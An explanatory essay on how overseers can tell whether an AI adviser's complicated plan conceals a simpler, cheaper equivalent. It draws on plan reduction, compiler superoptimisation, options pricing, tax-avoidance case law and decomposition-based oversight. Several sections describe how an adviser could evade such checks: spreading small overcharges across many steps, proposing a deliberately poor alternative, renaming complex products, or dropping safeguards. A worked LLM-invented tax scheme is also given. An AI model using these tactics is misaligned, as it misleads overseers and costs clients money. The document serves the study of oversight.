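A business or policy plan in ordinary language is harder to judge than a program, because nobody can run it on 2,000 inputs to settle a disagreement. A contract can also define "loss" or "business day" in an unusual way, as the web framework did with `format`, and a model that assumes the usual meaning will compare the wrong plans. Reversing the conditions in Wang and colleagues' language had a similar effect, lowering Opus-5.5's correct verdicts from 99% to 83% even though the prompt explained the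 rule.

Skill at comparing one kind of program doesn't always carry over to another, let alone to prose. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026), a model trained to compare Haskell programs became much better at judging the Python pairs in *EquiBench* that differed in algorithms or variable names, but improved little or not at all on C, assembly and graphics-card code.

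Some business decisions, such as how many vans to send to each depot, are already expressed as optimisation models, which specify quantities to choose, limits on them, and a goal such as the lowest cost. *ModelEquivBench* (2026) compares optimisation models that GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 wrote for 173 problems. An existing tool that compares the structure of such models rejected 51 pairs in which, according to an exact check, both models allowed the same choices, though they might still have ranked those choices differently. Comparing only the lowest cost can produce false matches, because two models can agree on it and still allow different choices, but it produced none in this study. In about one in six of the cases it attempted, the exact check could not work out which quantities in the two models corresponded.

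Someone first has to translate a prose plan into a formal version, and a language model may get the translation wrong. *ITPEval* (2026) tested five models on translating mathematical statements into the proof language Lean from other formal languages. Lean accepted 322 of the translations as well formed, but an automatic comparison could confirm the same meaning as a reference version for only 174 of them (54%). The comparison is limited, so some of the others may also be correct. Most business plans may be harder to translate, because they lack the exact meanings that these statements already had.

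The procedure "the manager approves each payment and the director reviews it" can be read in two ways. If the review is only for information, the manager alone decides, and a simpler plan without the director is equivalent. If the director can hold a payment while reviewing it, the two plans differ. A model could write a correct formula for either reading, and a solver could then give a valid proof or a counterexample. But the overseer can't learn from the formula or the solver's result which reading the company intends, and so has to ask before relying on the result.

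## How can an overseer find the simpler plan in the first place?

A solver can prove that two plans match, but someone has to think of the simpler one first. Proving a match settles the question, even if the overseer found the simpler plan by a lucky guess. If the overseer finds no simpler plan, they have learned much less, because a better search might have found one.

### What a failed search leaves open

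More computing power can't fully remove this asymmetry, because no program can work out, for every text, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose one could. A programmer could use it inside a second program that goes through all possible texts, shortest first, and prints the first one that no program under a million characters can print. Such a text must exist, since there are only finitely many programs that short. The second program would be under a million characters. If it were longer, the programmer could replace the million with a large enough number, which adds only a few digits. The second program would then print a text that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

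A computer can still find simpler programs by running all those shorter than the one it has, side by side, and checking which print the right text. But some of the others will still be running, and Turing's result means that no method can always tell whether they will ever finish.

A search can also fail simply because of the method it uses. In *Rewrite System Showdown*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two methods for simplifying formulas on the same 35 trigonometry exercises, with ten seconds for each. Both methods solved 26, but each solved some that the other didn't, so an overseer using only one would have missed some simpler formulas.

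An overseer can rule out simpler plans of a particular kind by checking all of them. Suppose an exchange lists 100 options on the index. There are 5,051 ways to combine a deposit with at most two of them, and a computer can calculate the best quantities for each. Vokata's search for better portfolios covered an even narrower class. If none of the 5,051 combinations does as well as the adviser's plan, the overseer has ruled out that kind of portfolio, though one with three options might still do as well.

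### Deleting steps

The easiest simpler plan to look for is the same plan with some steps missing. In automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions leading to a goal, fast software often produces plans with unnecessary actions. Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, describe a way to remove them:

1. Take out the first action.
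2. Go through the later actions in order, and also take out any that are no longer possible.
3. If the remaining actions still reach the goal, keep the shorter plan. Otherwise, put everything back.
4. Do the same for the next action, and continue to the end of the plan.

*Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives an example with a robot arm and four blocks on a table. The goal is to have block B on block A. The plan is to pick up C, put C on D, pick up B and put B on A. Removing any single action breaks the plan. Without the first, the arm has no block to put on D, and without the second, it is still holding C and can't pick up B. Action elimination removes both of these actions, because taking out the first makes the second impossible.

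The method is fast, since doubling the length of a plan only roughly quadruples the work, but it can miss the best deletion. In an office version of another example from Salerno and colleagues, a company must file forms A, B and C, and it can't file a form that is already on file. Its plan is to file A and B together, withdraw both, then file A, C and B one at a time. Action elimination first removes the joint filing, which makes the withdrawal impossible, and ends with three separate filings. Removing the withdrawal instead would have left two steps, the joint filing and form C.

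Finding the best deletion is NP-hard because one special case is the set cover problem, which is itself NP-hard. In that case, every step is always possible and achieves several of the plan's goals, and the task is to find the fewest steps that together achieve all the goals. A 40-step plan has about a trillion combinations of steps to try. Real plans are often easier. Salerno and colleagues found the best deletion for 683 of 700 plans, many of them hundreds of steps long, with a limit of 30 minutes per plan.

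They also measured how many redundant actions the programs' plans contained. In an average plan, about 4% of the actions were redundant for two of the five programs, and 23% for the worst. Yet only 0.7% of all actions had effects that contributed to nothing. Most redundant actions therefore seem to have a purpose, just as putting C on D frees the arm for B, and an overseer who looks only for actions that contribute nothing will miss them.

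*TrajEvolve* (2026) applies the same test to language-model agents in a simulated household. It removes each step from a successful run, replays the rest and labels the step necessary if the task fails. In one run, the agent opened two drawers unrelated to the task, and the replay marked those steps as redundant. But an agent that doesn't know where an object is has good reason to open drawers. The replay covers only that run's circumstances, so it can't show that the shorter run is equivalent.

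Deleting contracts would not help the client who has four of them, because removing any one changes the payoff. The package is needlessly complicated even though no part is redundant. The deposit is not one of the four contracts, so the overseer needs a method that can add something new.

### Asking "why not?"

An overseer who suspects a particular step can ask for the best plan that avoids it. Researchers call the answer a contrastive explanation because it explains a choice by comparing it with an alternative. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed computer-generated plans to 15 people and collected 168 questions, about 90% of which were contrastive. Participants most often asked why the plan included an action instead of leaving it out (75 questions).

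Their software turns the user's question into a restriction, adds it to the planning problem and runs the planner again. In their warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. Suppose a user asks why Jerry travels from shelf 4 to shelf 5. Jerry's route to shelf 6 takes 9 units of time with that move and 16 the other way round the ring. Without the move, the planner has to send Jerry the long way or give the job to Tom. If the new plan is slower, the user can see what the move was for; if it isn't, the move was unnecessary.

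The client's overseer could ask why the adviser needs more than two contracts. An honest adviser would produce the deposit and the sold put, and comparing the two plans would expose the markup. An adviser who profits from the package could instead offer a bad two-contract plan, or report that there wasn't a good one. Having someone else look for the simpler plan is safer. Even then, a planner can only use the actions in its model, so if the model includes shares and options but no deposits, the answer will be misleading even if no one is dishonest.

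A good explanation can also persuade people more than it should. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals. Contrastive explanations were much shorter than full ones and raised people's trust in the system and their confidence that it was correct. That extra trust is a problem if the adviser chose the comparison.

### Replacing parts with cheaper ones

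Compiler developers have methods that search for a new program instead of shortening the existing one. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes superoptimisation as an exhaustive search for alternative code, combined with a solver that checks equivalence. For example, the office rule releases a payment if "m and (m or d)" is true, where m is the manager's approval and d is the director's. A superoptimiser could try the shortest rules first. "Always pay" and "never pay" fail, but "m" gives the same result as the original rule for all four combinations of approvals, so the search stops.

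Because this search tries everything shorter first, it also proves that no shorter rule exists in the same language. But the number of candidates can be huge. With 20 possible instructions, there are 20¹⁵ programs of 15 instructions, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about a thousand years to check them all.

Equality saturation takes less computation because it considers only the programs that known rules can produce. Willsey, Nandi and colleagues (2020), in *egg*, explain it with the expression (a × 2) / 2. An ordinary optimiser applies one rule at a time and discards the old version. It might replace a × 2 with a bit shift, a faster operation with the same result, and then be unable to cancel the two 2s. Equality saturation keeps every version in a compact form called an e-graph. It applies the rules until they produce nothing new or time runs out, then picks the version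 that scores best on a measure the user supplies. In this example, the best version is a.

To simplify contracts this way, the overseer first has to write them in a precise form. Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward (2000), in *Composing contracts*, designed a small programming language for the purpose. Its building blocks, which UT Austin's *Finance Combinators* lists, include "and" for holding two contracts together and "give" for taking the other side of a contract. Vandenbroucke and Schrijvers, in *rigged contracts*, study the algebraic laws that such building blocks obey, and a rewriting program can use laws of that kind as its rules. With a plus sign for "and" and a minus sign for "give", the client's package becomes a deposit and a sold put in three steps:

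| Package | Rule that produces it |
|---|---|
| index + put(110) − call(110) − put(80) | *the adviser's proposal* |
| index + (110 − index) − put(80) | put(K) − call(K) = K − index |
| 110 − put(80) | x + (y − x) = y |
| deposit of 104.76 − put(80) | 110 for certain in a year = a deposit of 110 ÷ 1.05 |

The order of steps can matter here too. Suppose the software first groups the package into a covered call (the index and the call) and a put spread (the two puts). The put and call that should combine are now in different products, so an optimiser that had discarded the original list could no longer apply the parity rule. An e-graph keeps the original list, so the rule still applies.

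But the software needs to have the parity rule. Without it, equality saturation would finish and return the four contracts unchanged, and the overseer would know only that the remaining rules can't simplify them. The bank examiners who reportedly couldn't recognise Russell Sage's loans may not have known this rule.

### Asking a second AI for the simplest way

The overseer can also ask another AI for the simplest way to reach the same goal without showing it the adviser's plan, so that it has no reason to start from four contracts. The overseer then compares the cost and risk of the two plans.

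The answer depends on how the overseer describes the goal. If the request is for something that pays 110, less any amount by which the index ends below 80, the second AI should suggest a deposit and a sold put. If the request is for a safe place to keep 100 for a year, it may suggest only a deposit. Both answers are useful, as the payoffs on an investment of 100 show:

| Index at the end of the year | Four contracts | Deposit and sold put | Deposit only |
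|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110.00 | 113.40 | 105.00 |
| 75 | 105.00 | 108.40 | 105.00 |
| 60 | 90.00 | 93.40 | 105.00 |
| 0 | 30.00 | 33.40 | 105.00 |

An overseer can see the rent by comparing the package with the deposit and sold put, which beat it in every row. Comparing the package with the plain deposit shows the risk, since a client who chooses the deposit gives up at most 5 and avoids a possible loss of 70. Neither comparison requires knowing about put–call parity. If the second AI finds nothing better, the adviser's plan has passed one test, but the second AI may have missed a better plan.

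### How much of an AI's work is removable?

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, ran the deletion test on 7,660 successful patches, or sets of code changes, from 18 models. They removed one block of changed lines at a time and reran the task's tests. In an average patch, the tests still passed after the individual removal of 11% of the code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and 20% on DeepSWE, which has larger tasks. The figures for human developers' patches were about 14% and 21%, so by this measure the agents were no more wasteful than people.

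The agents' patches looked much more bloated than that. On the real bugs, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. But about three-quarters of the edits that the tests didn't require were new tests or documentation, which a reviewer may well want.

Removing a block can also change what a patch does even if the tests still pass. Goel and colleagues had a model write extra checks for 3,559 of the unneeded blocks. They ran each check on the agent's patch, the patch without the block, and the developer's own fix.

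| Effect of removing the block | Share |
|---|---|
| No difference found | 11.5% |
| The program behaves more like the developer's version | 44.6% |
| The program behaves less like the developer's version | 35.5% |
| Mixed, or unlike the developer's version either way | 8.4% |

So only about one in nine of these blocks did nothing the checks could detect. Nearly half made a change nobody had asked for, which a reviewer needs to know about. The amount of removable code could be larger, because Goel and colleagues removed blocks one at a time. Two blocks that can only be removed together, like the robot's two moves with block C, would both count as needed. Even the most thorough version of *TRIM* (2026), a tool that shrinks AI-written patches by shortening the agent's run, can miss such pairs because it stops when no single further reduction is possible.

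Agents that operate a computer through its screen also take extra steps. *UI-CUBE* (2025) found that they needed 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that the leading agents' runs were much longer than necessary. The agents in both studies are now old, and even when people take a shorter route, the agent's route may have no steps that could simply be deleted.

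*Draw2Think* (2026) tested removal with an AI that solves geometry problems by drawing figures. The researchers took 86 problems where the AI had erased part of a figure and reran it without the ability to erase. It used between 17% and 46% fewer tool calls, depending on the type of problem, and accuracy rose slightly, from 93.0% to 94.2%. But seven answers changed, three of them from right to wrong, so an overseer who compared only average accuracy would have wrongly judged the two versions equivalent.

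### When the simpler plan drops a safeguard

In the 35.5% of cases in the table, the developer's fix had the same behaviour as the block, but no test checked for it. This is a risk for anyone who wants to cut steps automatically.

Goel and colleagues tried two ways of cutting unneeded code without using the benchmark's own tests for the fix. In the first, they removed every block that could go without causing the agent's tests or the project's existing tests to fail. This found 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks removed were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. In the second, they asked the models to justify each part of their own patch and drop whatever they couldn't justify. This broke fewer than 2% of the patches but found only 36% of the unneeded code.

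Safeguards are especially easy to lose because they do nothing in an ordinary run. Suppose a plan backs up a database and then upgrades it. If the stated goal is only an upgraded database, action elimination will delete the backup, because the upgrade works without it. If the overseer adds "a backup exists" to the goal, the step stays. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, by Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, similarly cuts a plan to fit a budget by removing the actions that serve the least valuable goals, so a safeguard stays only if someone has given it enough value.

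Some protective code is excessive. Wang and colleagues measured how much longer agents' bug fixes were than the reference fixes, and had two AI judges label the reasons for the extra length. The judges found overly defensive code in 20–30% of the longer fixes, and changes beyond the scope of the task in 50–65%. To tell a useful safeguard from an excessive one, the overseer can ask the adviser for a case where removing it would do harm, then run the versions with and without it in that case.

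### When both AIs miss the same plan

A second search adds little if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Hong and colleagues also ran their two methods on 5,786 inequalities from a compiler. Equality saturation failed on 3,127 of them. The other method applies rules at random and favours changes that simplify the formula. It solved 43% of the full set, but only 184 (6%) of the inequalities that equality saturation failed on. Both methods used the same rules, which Hong and colleagues describe as relatively weak, and neither could make up for a missing rule.

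Two language models may miss the same simpler plan if they learned from similar text and similar human ratings. If neither uses put–call parity, asking both is no better than asking one. The second AI may also judge the plans poorly. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites evidence that AI judges favour longer answers. An overseer can reduce these problems by using a different kind of search, such as a rewriting program with the parity rule built in, and by comparing the payoffs in a table instead of asking for an overall opinion.

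### Short plans that hide complexity

If overseers prefer short plans, an adviser can shorten the plan without making it simpler. A bank could sell the client a single note that pays what the four contracts pay. The note is simpler than a deposit and a sold put if the overseer counts contracts, but at a price of 100 it has the same markup as the package. A covered call and a put spread also count as two products, the same number as the deposit and the put.

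Step counts have the same weakness. *ComponentBench* (2026) compares agents with people on small computer tasks, and in one set-up a "step" can contain up to four actions. Even with that advantage, Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2% of the tasks but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person needed.

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, since a language could have a one-word command for the bank's note. For long enough programs, the choice of language makes little difference, because a programmer can define the missing command once and reuse it. But the definition can be longer than a plan with four parts, so the choice of language can matter for a plan that short.

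The overseer therefore has to choose the basic parts before counting. For investments, these could be deposits, shares and exchange-listed options, which have public prices. The note then counts as a deposit and a sold put, plus a markup that the bank has to explain. For code, a call to an unfamiliar function would count as everything inside that function. Counting this way takes longer, but the adviser can no longer lower the count by giving a complicated thing a short name.

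## How do courts decide that a chain of steps is one simple deal?

A tax adviser can often add steps to a deal until it meets every condition for a lower tax. For about a century, American courts have responded by taxing the simpler deal that the steps amount to. Judges rarely have to find that simpler deal themselves, because the government's lawyers propose one.

### A company that lasted six days

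In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had simply handed them to her as a dividend, she would have owed tax on their full value. She took a longer route:

1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill.
2. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory.
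3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received its only assets, the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

The law allowed shareholders to receive shares untaxed in a "reorganization", which included a transfer of assets to another company that the same shareholders controlled. Step 2 was such a transfer, so Gregory reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88, the sale price of $133,333.33 minus a cost of $57,325.45. The tax commissioner treated the whole sale price as a dividend.

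A tax board sided with Gregory, but the Second Circuit appeals court reversed the decision in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). It held that facts can match the dictionary definition of every term in a statute without being what Congress meant to cover. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). It accepted that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax, so it put Gregory's motive aside and asked what else the steps had done. Averill had conducted no business and was never meant to. The Court held that a reorganization had to reorganize a business, and it called Gregory's steps "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance".

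In the terms used for the four contracts, the Court compared the outcomes of two plans, leaving out tax. Gregory ended up with the same shares either way, so the plans were equivalent. The Court still had to interpret the statute, because Congress sometimes wants to reward a particular form of transaction.

### Three tests that can disagree

Courts later developed the step transaction doctrine, under which they treat formally separate steps as one deal. They use three tests to decide when to do this. Suppose Ruth wants to give her son $38,000, but tax applies to anything above $19,000 that she gives one person in a year. She gives $19,000 to him and $19,000 to his wife, and a week later his wife gives him her $19,000.

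Under the binding commitment test, a court joins the steps only if the parties had formally committed to completing them. Ruth's daughter-in-law was free to keep the money, so Ruth made two gifts. Under the mutual interdependence test, a court asks whether one step would have been pointless without the others. A gift to a daughter-in-law can make sense on its own, so there are still two gifts. Under the end result test, a court joins steps that someone planned from the start to reach a particular outcome. Ruth always meant the money for her son, so she made one gift of $38,000 and owes tax.

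Small changes to the story alter the answers:

| Who receives the second $19,000 | Binding commitment | Mutual interdependence | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter-in-law, free to keep it | Two gifts | Two gifts | One gift |
| Son's colleague, a stranger to Ruth, free to keep it | Two gifts | One gift | One gift |
| The colleague, after signing a promise to pass it on | One gift | One gift | One gift |

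Ruth can avoid the binding commitment test by putting nothing in writing. The end result test is harder to avoid, but it depends on her intent, which she may be able to hide.

An overseer who receives a complete plan from an AI hardly needs these tests, since the AI has already presented the steps as parts of one plan. The tests become useful when an agent requests approval for one action at a time. The mutual interdependence test is then the easiest to apply, because the overseer can ask what use an action would be if the agent stopped after it.

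### Three lawful contracts and a forbidden loan

Centuries earlier, the Catholic Church had to decide whether the merchants' triple contract of partnership, insurance and sale was a forbidden loan at interest.

Suppose an investor puts 100 into a merchant's voyage and expects a profit of 10 on average, but could lose everything. The investor gives up 3 of the expected profit, and in return the merchant insures the 100. The investor then sells the remaining uncertain profit, worth 7 on average, to the merchant for a fixed 5. The merchant owes the investor 105 whatever happens to the voyage, so the whole deal is a loan at 5%.

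Defenders of the triple contract argued that the investor could lawfully have made each of the three contracts with a different person, so making them all with the same merchant could not be wrong. The theologian Johann Eck defended it in a public debate at Bologna in 1515. In 1586 Pope Sixtus V condemned partnerships that guaranteed the investor's capital and a fixed return, though some theologians kept defending the triple contract. Their argument has some force, but three contracts with the same merchant amount to just a loan. With three different partners, the investor would bear the risk that an insurer failed to pay, and the merchant would still share a real risk with somebody.

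### The economic substance test and its penalties

Congress wrote a test of this kind into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). Where the "economic substance doctrine" is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if, apart from its effect on federal income tax, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. If the transaction fails either condition, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit.

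The taxpayer also owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the return did not disclose the transaction. A company that avoided $10 million this way would owe $12 million or $14 million in total. The law firm Proskauer points out that the taxpayer cannot use the usual defence of reasonable cause.

An overseer could adapt the first condition by replacing the tax saving with the adviser's income. The overseer would then ask whether, apart from paying the adviser, the four contracts do anything for the client that a deposit and a sold put would not. Judging by the payoffs alone, they don't. The second condition is harder to adapt because it requires evidence about the proposer's reasons.

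### Sixteen drafts of Project Soy

The most important recent case concerns Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company that controlled the Belgian firm Telenet through a holding company. In December 2018 it sold its stake to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. That sale was the last of four steps in a plan codenamed Project Soy.

The first three steps rearranged debts, shares and legal forms inside the group, which gave the Belgian holding company about $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. Under the tax code, Liberty Global could treat its gain on the sale as a dividend, up to the amount of those earnings, and then deduct that dividend. It would normally have owed tax on the earnings, but that tax applied only if the Belgian company had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. Liberty Global sold on 28 December, so it avoided tax on both the earnings and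 the gain.

Liberty Global sued for a refund of almost $110 million. It admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. But it argued that the doctrine was not relevant, because the plan complied with every rule and used ordinary steps such as forming a company and choosing its legal form. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the Tenth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. It upheld a ruling that ignored the first three steps and taxed what was left, a sale at a gain of $2.4 billion.

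The majority judged Project Soy as a whole. Liberty Global had carried out all the steps within four days and conceded that it would probably not have taken the first three without the fourth. The majority reasoned that if ordinary steps protected a plan, advisers would add some to every scheme. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) draws the lesson that the scope of a transaction should be defined carefully.

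Judge Allison Eid, who dissented, would have examined the steps individually. She argued that the doctrine is relevant only where the wording of a tax provision depends on economic reality, as "loss" and "indebtedness" do, and that the choice of when to sell a company does not. The government also accepted that it would have taxed the same earnings if the sale had come on the last day of the year, so in her view it couldn't call them artificial just because the sale came three days earlier. Eid relied on *Cottage Savings* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed a deduction for losses on a sale that the taxpayer made to reduce its tax and that barely changed its economic position.

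In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, though three of its twelve judges favoured rehearing it. According to Chamberlain's *Relevant?*, the April decision was the first by an appeals court on when the codified doctrine is relevant. That decision is hard to reconcile with *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), in which the US Tax Court called relevance a separate question that a judge must answer first. Mondaq's *Economic Substance Back on the Docket* notes that the Tax Court gave no test for answering it. The taxpayers, who had deducted premiums paid under small insurance arrangements, still lost.

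### Honest complexity and schemes built around rules

Taxpayers can't easily plan around a doctrine when judges disagree about where it starts. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation argues in *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* that many innocent decisions are partly about tax. Someone who sells a losing share in December to claim the loss, or chooses a loan over new shares because interest is deductible, may have no other reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeated Eid's complaint that the ruling gives the government a "blank check". A paper-industry group, whose brief Conventus Law describes, objected that companies acting in good faith could face automatic penalties without fair notice of the standard. All three groups supported Liberty Global in court, but Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine* also finds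 no meaningful guidance in the decision. Observers told Bloomberg Tax, in *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026), that the tax authority would gain more freedom to act.

The opposing argument, made in a congressional report that the Tenth Circuit quotes, is that precise rules need a broad standard alongside them because no legislature can foresee every combination of its own rules. Liberty Global planned Project Soy around one such gap in the rules, and the final version was the sixteenth draft. The Treasury wrote a precise rule to close the gap only in 2019, after the sale, and the district court struck it down because the Treasury had issued it without public consultation. *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (Federal Tax Procedure, 2026) calls the steps farcical and the ruling correct.

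Liberty Global's admissions make it a poor example of honest complexity. The critics are worried about the next company, which has mixed reasons and has made no such admissions. An overseer of AI plans can use a vaguer standard than a tax court can, because when a plan is wrongly rejected, the client loses the benefit of that plan but nobody pays a 40% penalty.

### Searching the tax code with AI

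Precise rules may become easier to exploit when software can search them. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, suggests that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do. In 2022, Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme had already proposed using this ability defensively, in a system called Shelter Check that would read the text of tax law and report possible schemes. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) says the aim is to let the tax authority, Congress and the courts find schemes before accountants and lawyers do. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, instead translated some tax rules into code and let simulated taxpayers search for profitable sequences of actions, but the translation is expensive.

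Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, the three Shelter Check researchers, later tested language models on 36 known American tax schemes in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). Most of the schemes came from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. For each one, the researchers also wrote a version with one step changed so that it could not achieve its goals. They asked each model whether the claim that the scheme worked was at least "viable", meaning legally arguable. An expert would say yes to all the real schemes and no to all the altered ones.

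| Model | Real schemes called viable | Spoiled schemes called viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

When asked whether the spoiled schemes were legally correct, the first three models rejected all 36. That score means little, because the researchers had rewritten the spoiled steps until the models got them all right. On earlier versions, the models kept assuming unstated facts that would make the scheme work. An overseer's assistant with this habit would accept flawed schemes by assuming facts that the adviser never stated.

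Older models also tried to invent schemes from the same starting facts, goals and legal texts. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 attempts and 7 of Claude 3.5's would work under the law provided. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new, and *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) presents it as fulfilling the researchers' 2022 prediction.

In that scheme, a taxpayer joins an investment fund that makes two opposite bets. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, one bet loses 100 and the other gains 100. The fund closes the losing bet first, so the taxpayer deducts 90. The other members put in more money, reducing the taxpayer's share to 20%. When the fund closes the winning bet later in the year, the taxpayer reports a gain of 20. The bets broke even, but the taxpayer has a net deduction of 70. A court could still ask what purpose the bets served apart from tax, as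 one did with Averill.

Models judged such inventions poorly. o3 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.48 and Claude 4 scored 0.30, where 1 means ranking the schemes in the same order as the expert and 0 means no relationship between the rankings. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The scores also measure how well models judge whether a scheme would save tax, not whether its steps amount to a simpler deal. A model could judge the tax saving correctly without identifying the dividend in Gregory's four steps.

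### What a court can see

The Supreme Court ruled on Gregory's plan more than six years after she carried it out. By then it was certain that the new company, Averill, had never done any business. An overseer in September 1928 would have had to rely on Gregory's account of what the company was going to do. In Liberty Global, the judges could read internal documents in which the target was called a "last day of year rule/mismatch", and the government could formally require the company to admit or deny the purpose of each step. An overseer can keep an AI's instructions and drafts, but they may not show why the AI chose a step.

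Courts can also wait until after a deal is done to judge it, because the government can still collect the tax then, plus a penalty. But an overseer can't recover client records that a plan has leaked. A fine might deter the company that runs an AI adviser, but it is unclear what would deter the AI itself.

On the other hand, an overseer can refuse a plan before it does harm, and can often simulate it with and without a suspicious step. The overseer could also imitate a court's hindsight by withholding the adviser's fee until the year ends. But if the index ends at 100, the client with four contracts will receive 110 as promised, and the overseer won't be able to detect the markup or the risk from the sold put by looking at that payment.

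## Does checking a plan part by part reveal what it hides?

The Tenth Circuit judged Project Soy as a whole, while Judge Eid would have examined its steps individually. An overseer may have to check a plan step by step, as Eid would, if it is too long for any one person or model to follow. AI safety researchers call this decomposition. The overseer splits a question or plan into parts, has someone check each part separately, and combines the results. Factored cognition is the more ambitious idea that most difficult thinking can be divided among workers who each see only a small piece. Decomposition works well when a flaw is contained in one part, but in the client's package, the deposit and most of the markup are not contained in any single part.

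### Building hard answers from easy ones

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned decomposition into a way of training AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. They call it iterated amplification. One round goes as follows:

1. A person receives a hard question and puts a series of easier subquestions to copies of an AI.
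2. The person reads the answers and combines them into an answer to the original question.
3. The AI trains to give that combined answer by itself.

At first the AI's answers are useless, so the person can only answer questions that they can handle without its help. Once the AI has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a simple program did the splitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can usefully split real questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still treats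 the question of which tasks can be usefully split as an open problem.

### One round on the four contracts

Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the client should accept the adviser's package. The overseer asks whether each contract is really a deposit and whether its price is within 1.00 of its fair value. A separate copy of an AI assistant answers for each contract and sees only that contract. If the strike-110 call is worth 18.00, then by put-call parity the strike-110 put is worth 22.76.

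| Contract | Really a deposit? | Fair value | Client's price | Client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, bought | No | 100.00 | 100.81 | 0.81 |
| Put, strike 110, bought | No | 22.76 | 23.57 | 0.81 |
| Call, strike 110, sold | No | 18.00 | 17.19 | 0.81 |
| Put, strike 80, sold | No | 8.00 | 7.19 | 0.81 |

The overseer learns that the plan consists of four genuine contracts at acceptable prices, and approves it. Every answer is correct, so cleverer assistants wouldn't help. An obfuscated argument is a different problem because it contains at least one false step that nobody can feasibly find.

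### Why no part looks like a deposit

If the overseer replaces each contract with an equivalent one, the whole package stays equivalent to the original, because its payoff is the sum of the four contracts' payoffs. The same holds for programs and office procedures, as long as the list of outcomes includes everything one part can pass to another.

Two plans can be equivalent even when their parts don't match. The index holding, the bought put and the sold call each have a payoff that depends on the index, so none of them is a deposit, but together they always pay 110, as a deposit would. An overseer who compares the parts and finds no match therefore still can't tell whether the whole plans are equivalent.

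Looking at one part can also make a harmless step seem dangerous. The client owns the index, so if it keeps rising, the gain on the index offsets the loss on the sold call. An assistant who sees only the call would warn that the client's loss is unlimited. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which tests automatic checks on a model's reasoning, similarly reports that a check without context can reject a claim that is true under the assumptions of the problem.

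### How small charges get through

If each of k steps may cost up to ε more than it should, and the charges simply add up, then

total hidden charge ≤ k × ε

With four contracts and a tolerance of 1.00 each, the limit is 4.00, and the client's 3.24 is below that. With the same tolerance, a 40-step plan could hide 40.00. The total can be even higher if the charges compound, since an extra 1% at each of 40 steps raises the final price by 49%.

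A fixed tolerance per step therefore rewards needless complexity. If the adviser had spread the 3.24 over two contracts, each would have been off by 1.62 and the overseer would have rejected both. The overseer could instead allow 1.00 for the whole plan, or 0.25 per contract, and would then reject all four. But an honest valuation of an option can easily be off by more than 0.25, so the overseer would also reject many fair contracts.

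An overseer can reduce this problem by adding up the differences before judging them. Suppose a plan contains 100 purchases, each overcharged by 0.20, and the overseer's estimates of the fair prices are typically off by 0.50 in either direction. No single overcharge stands out, but if the errors are independent, they largely cancel when added. The estimated total is then typically off by only 5 (0.50 × √100), while the total overcharge is 20.

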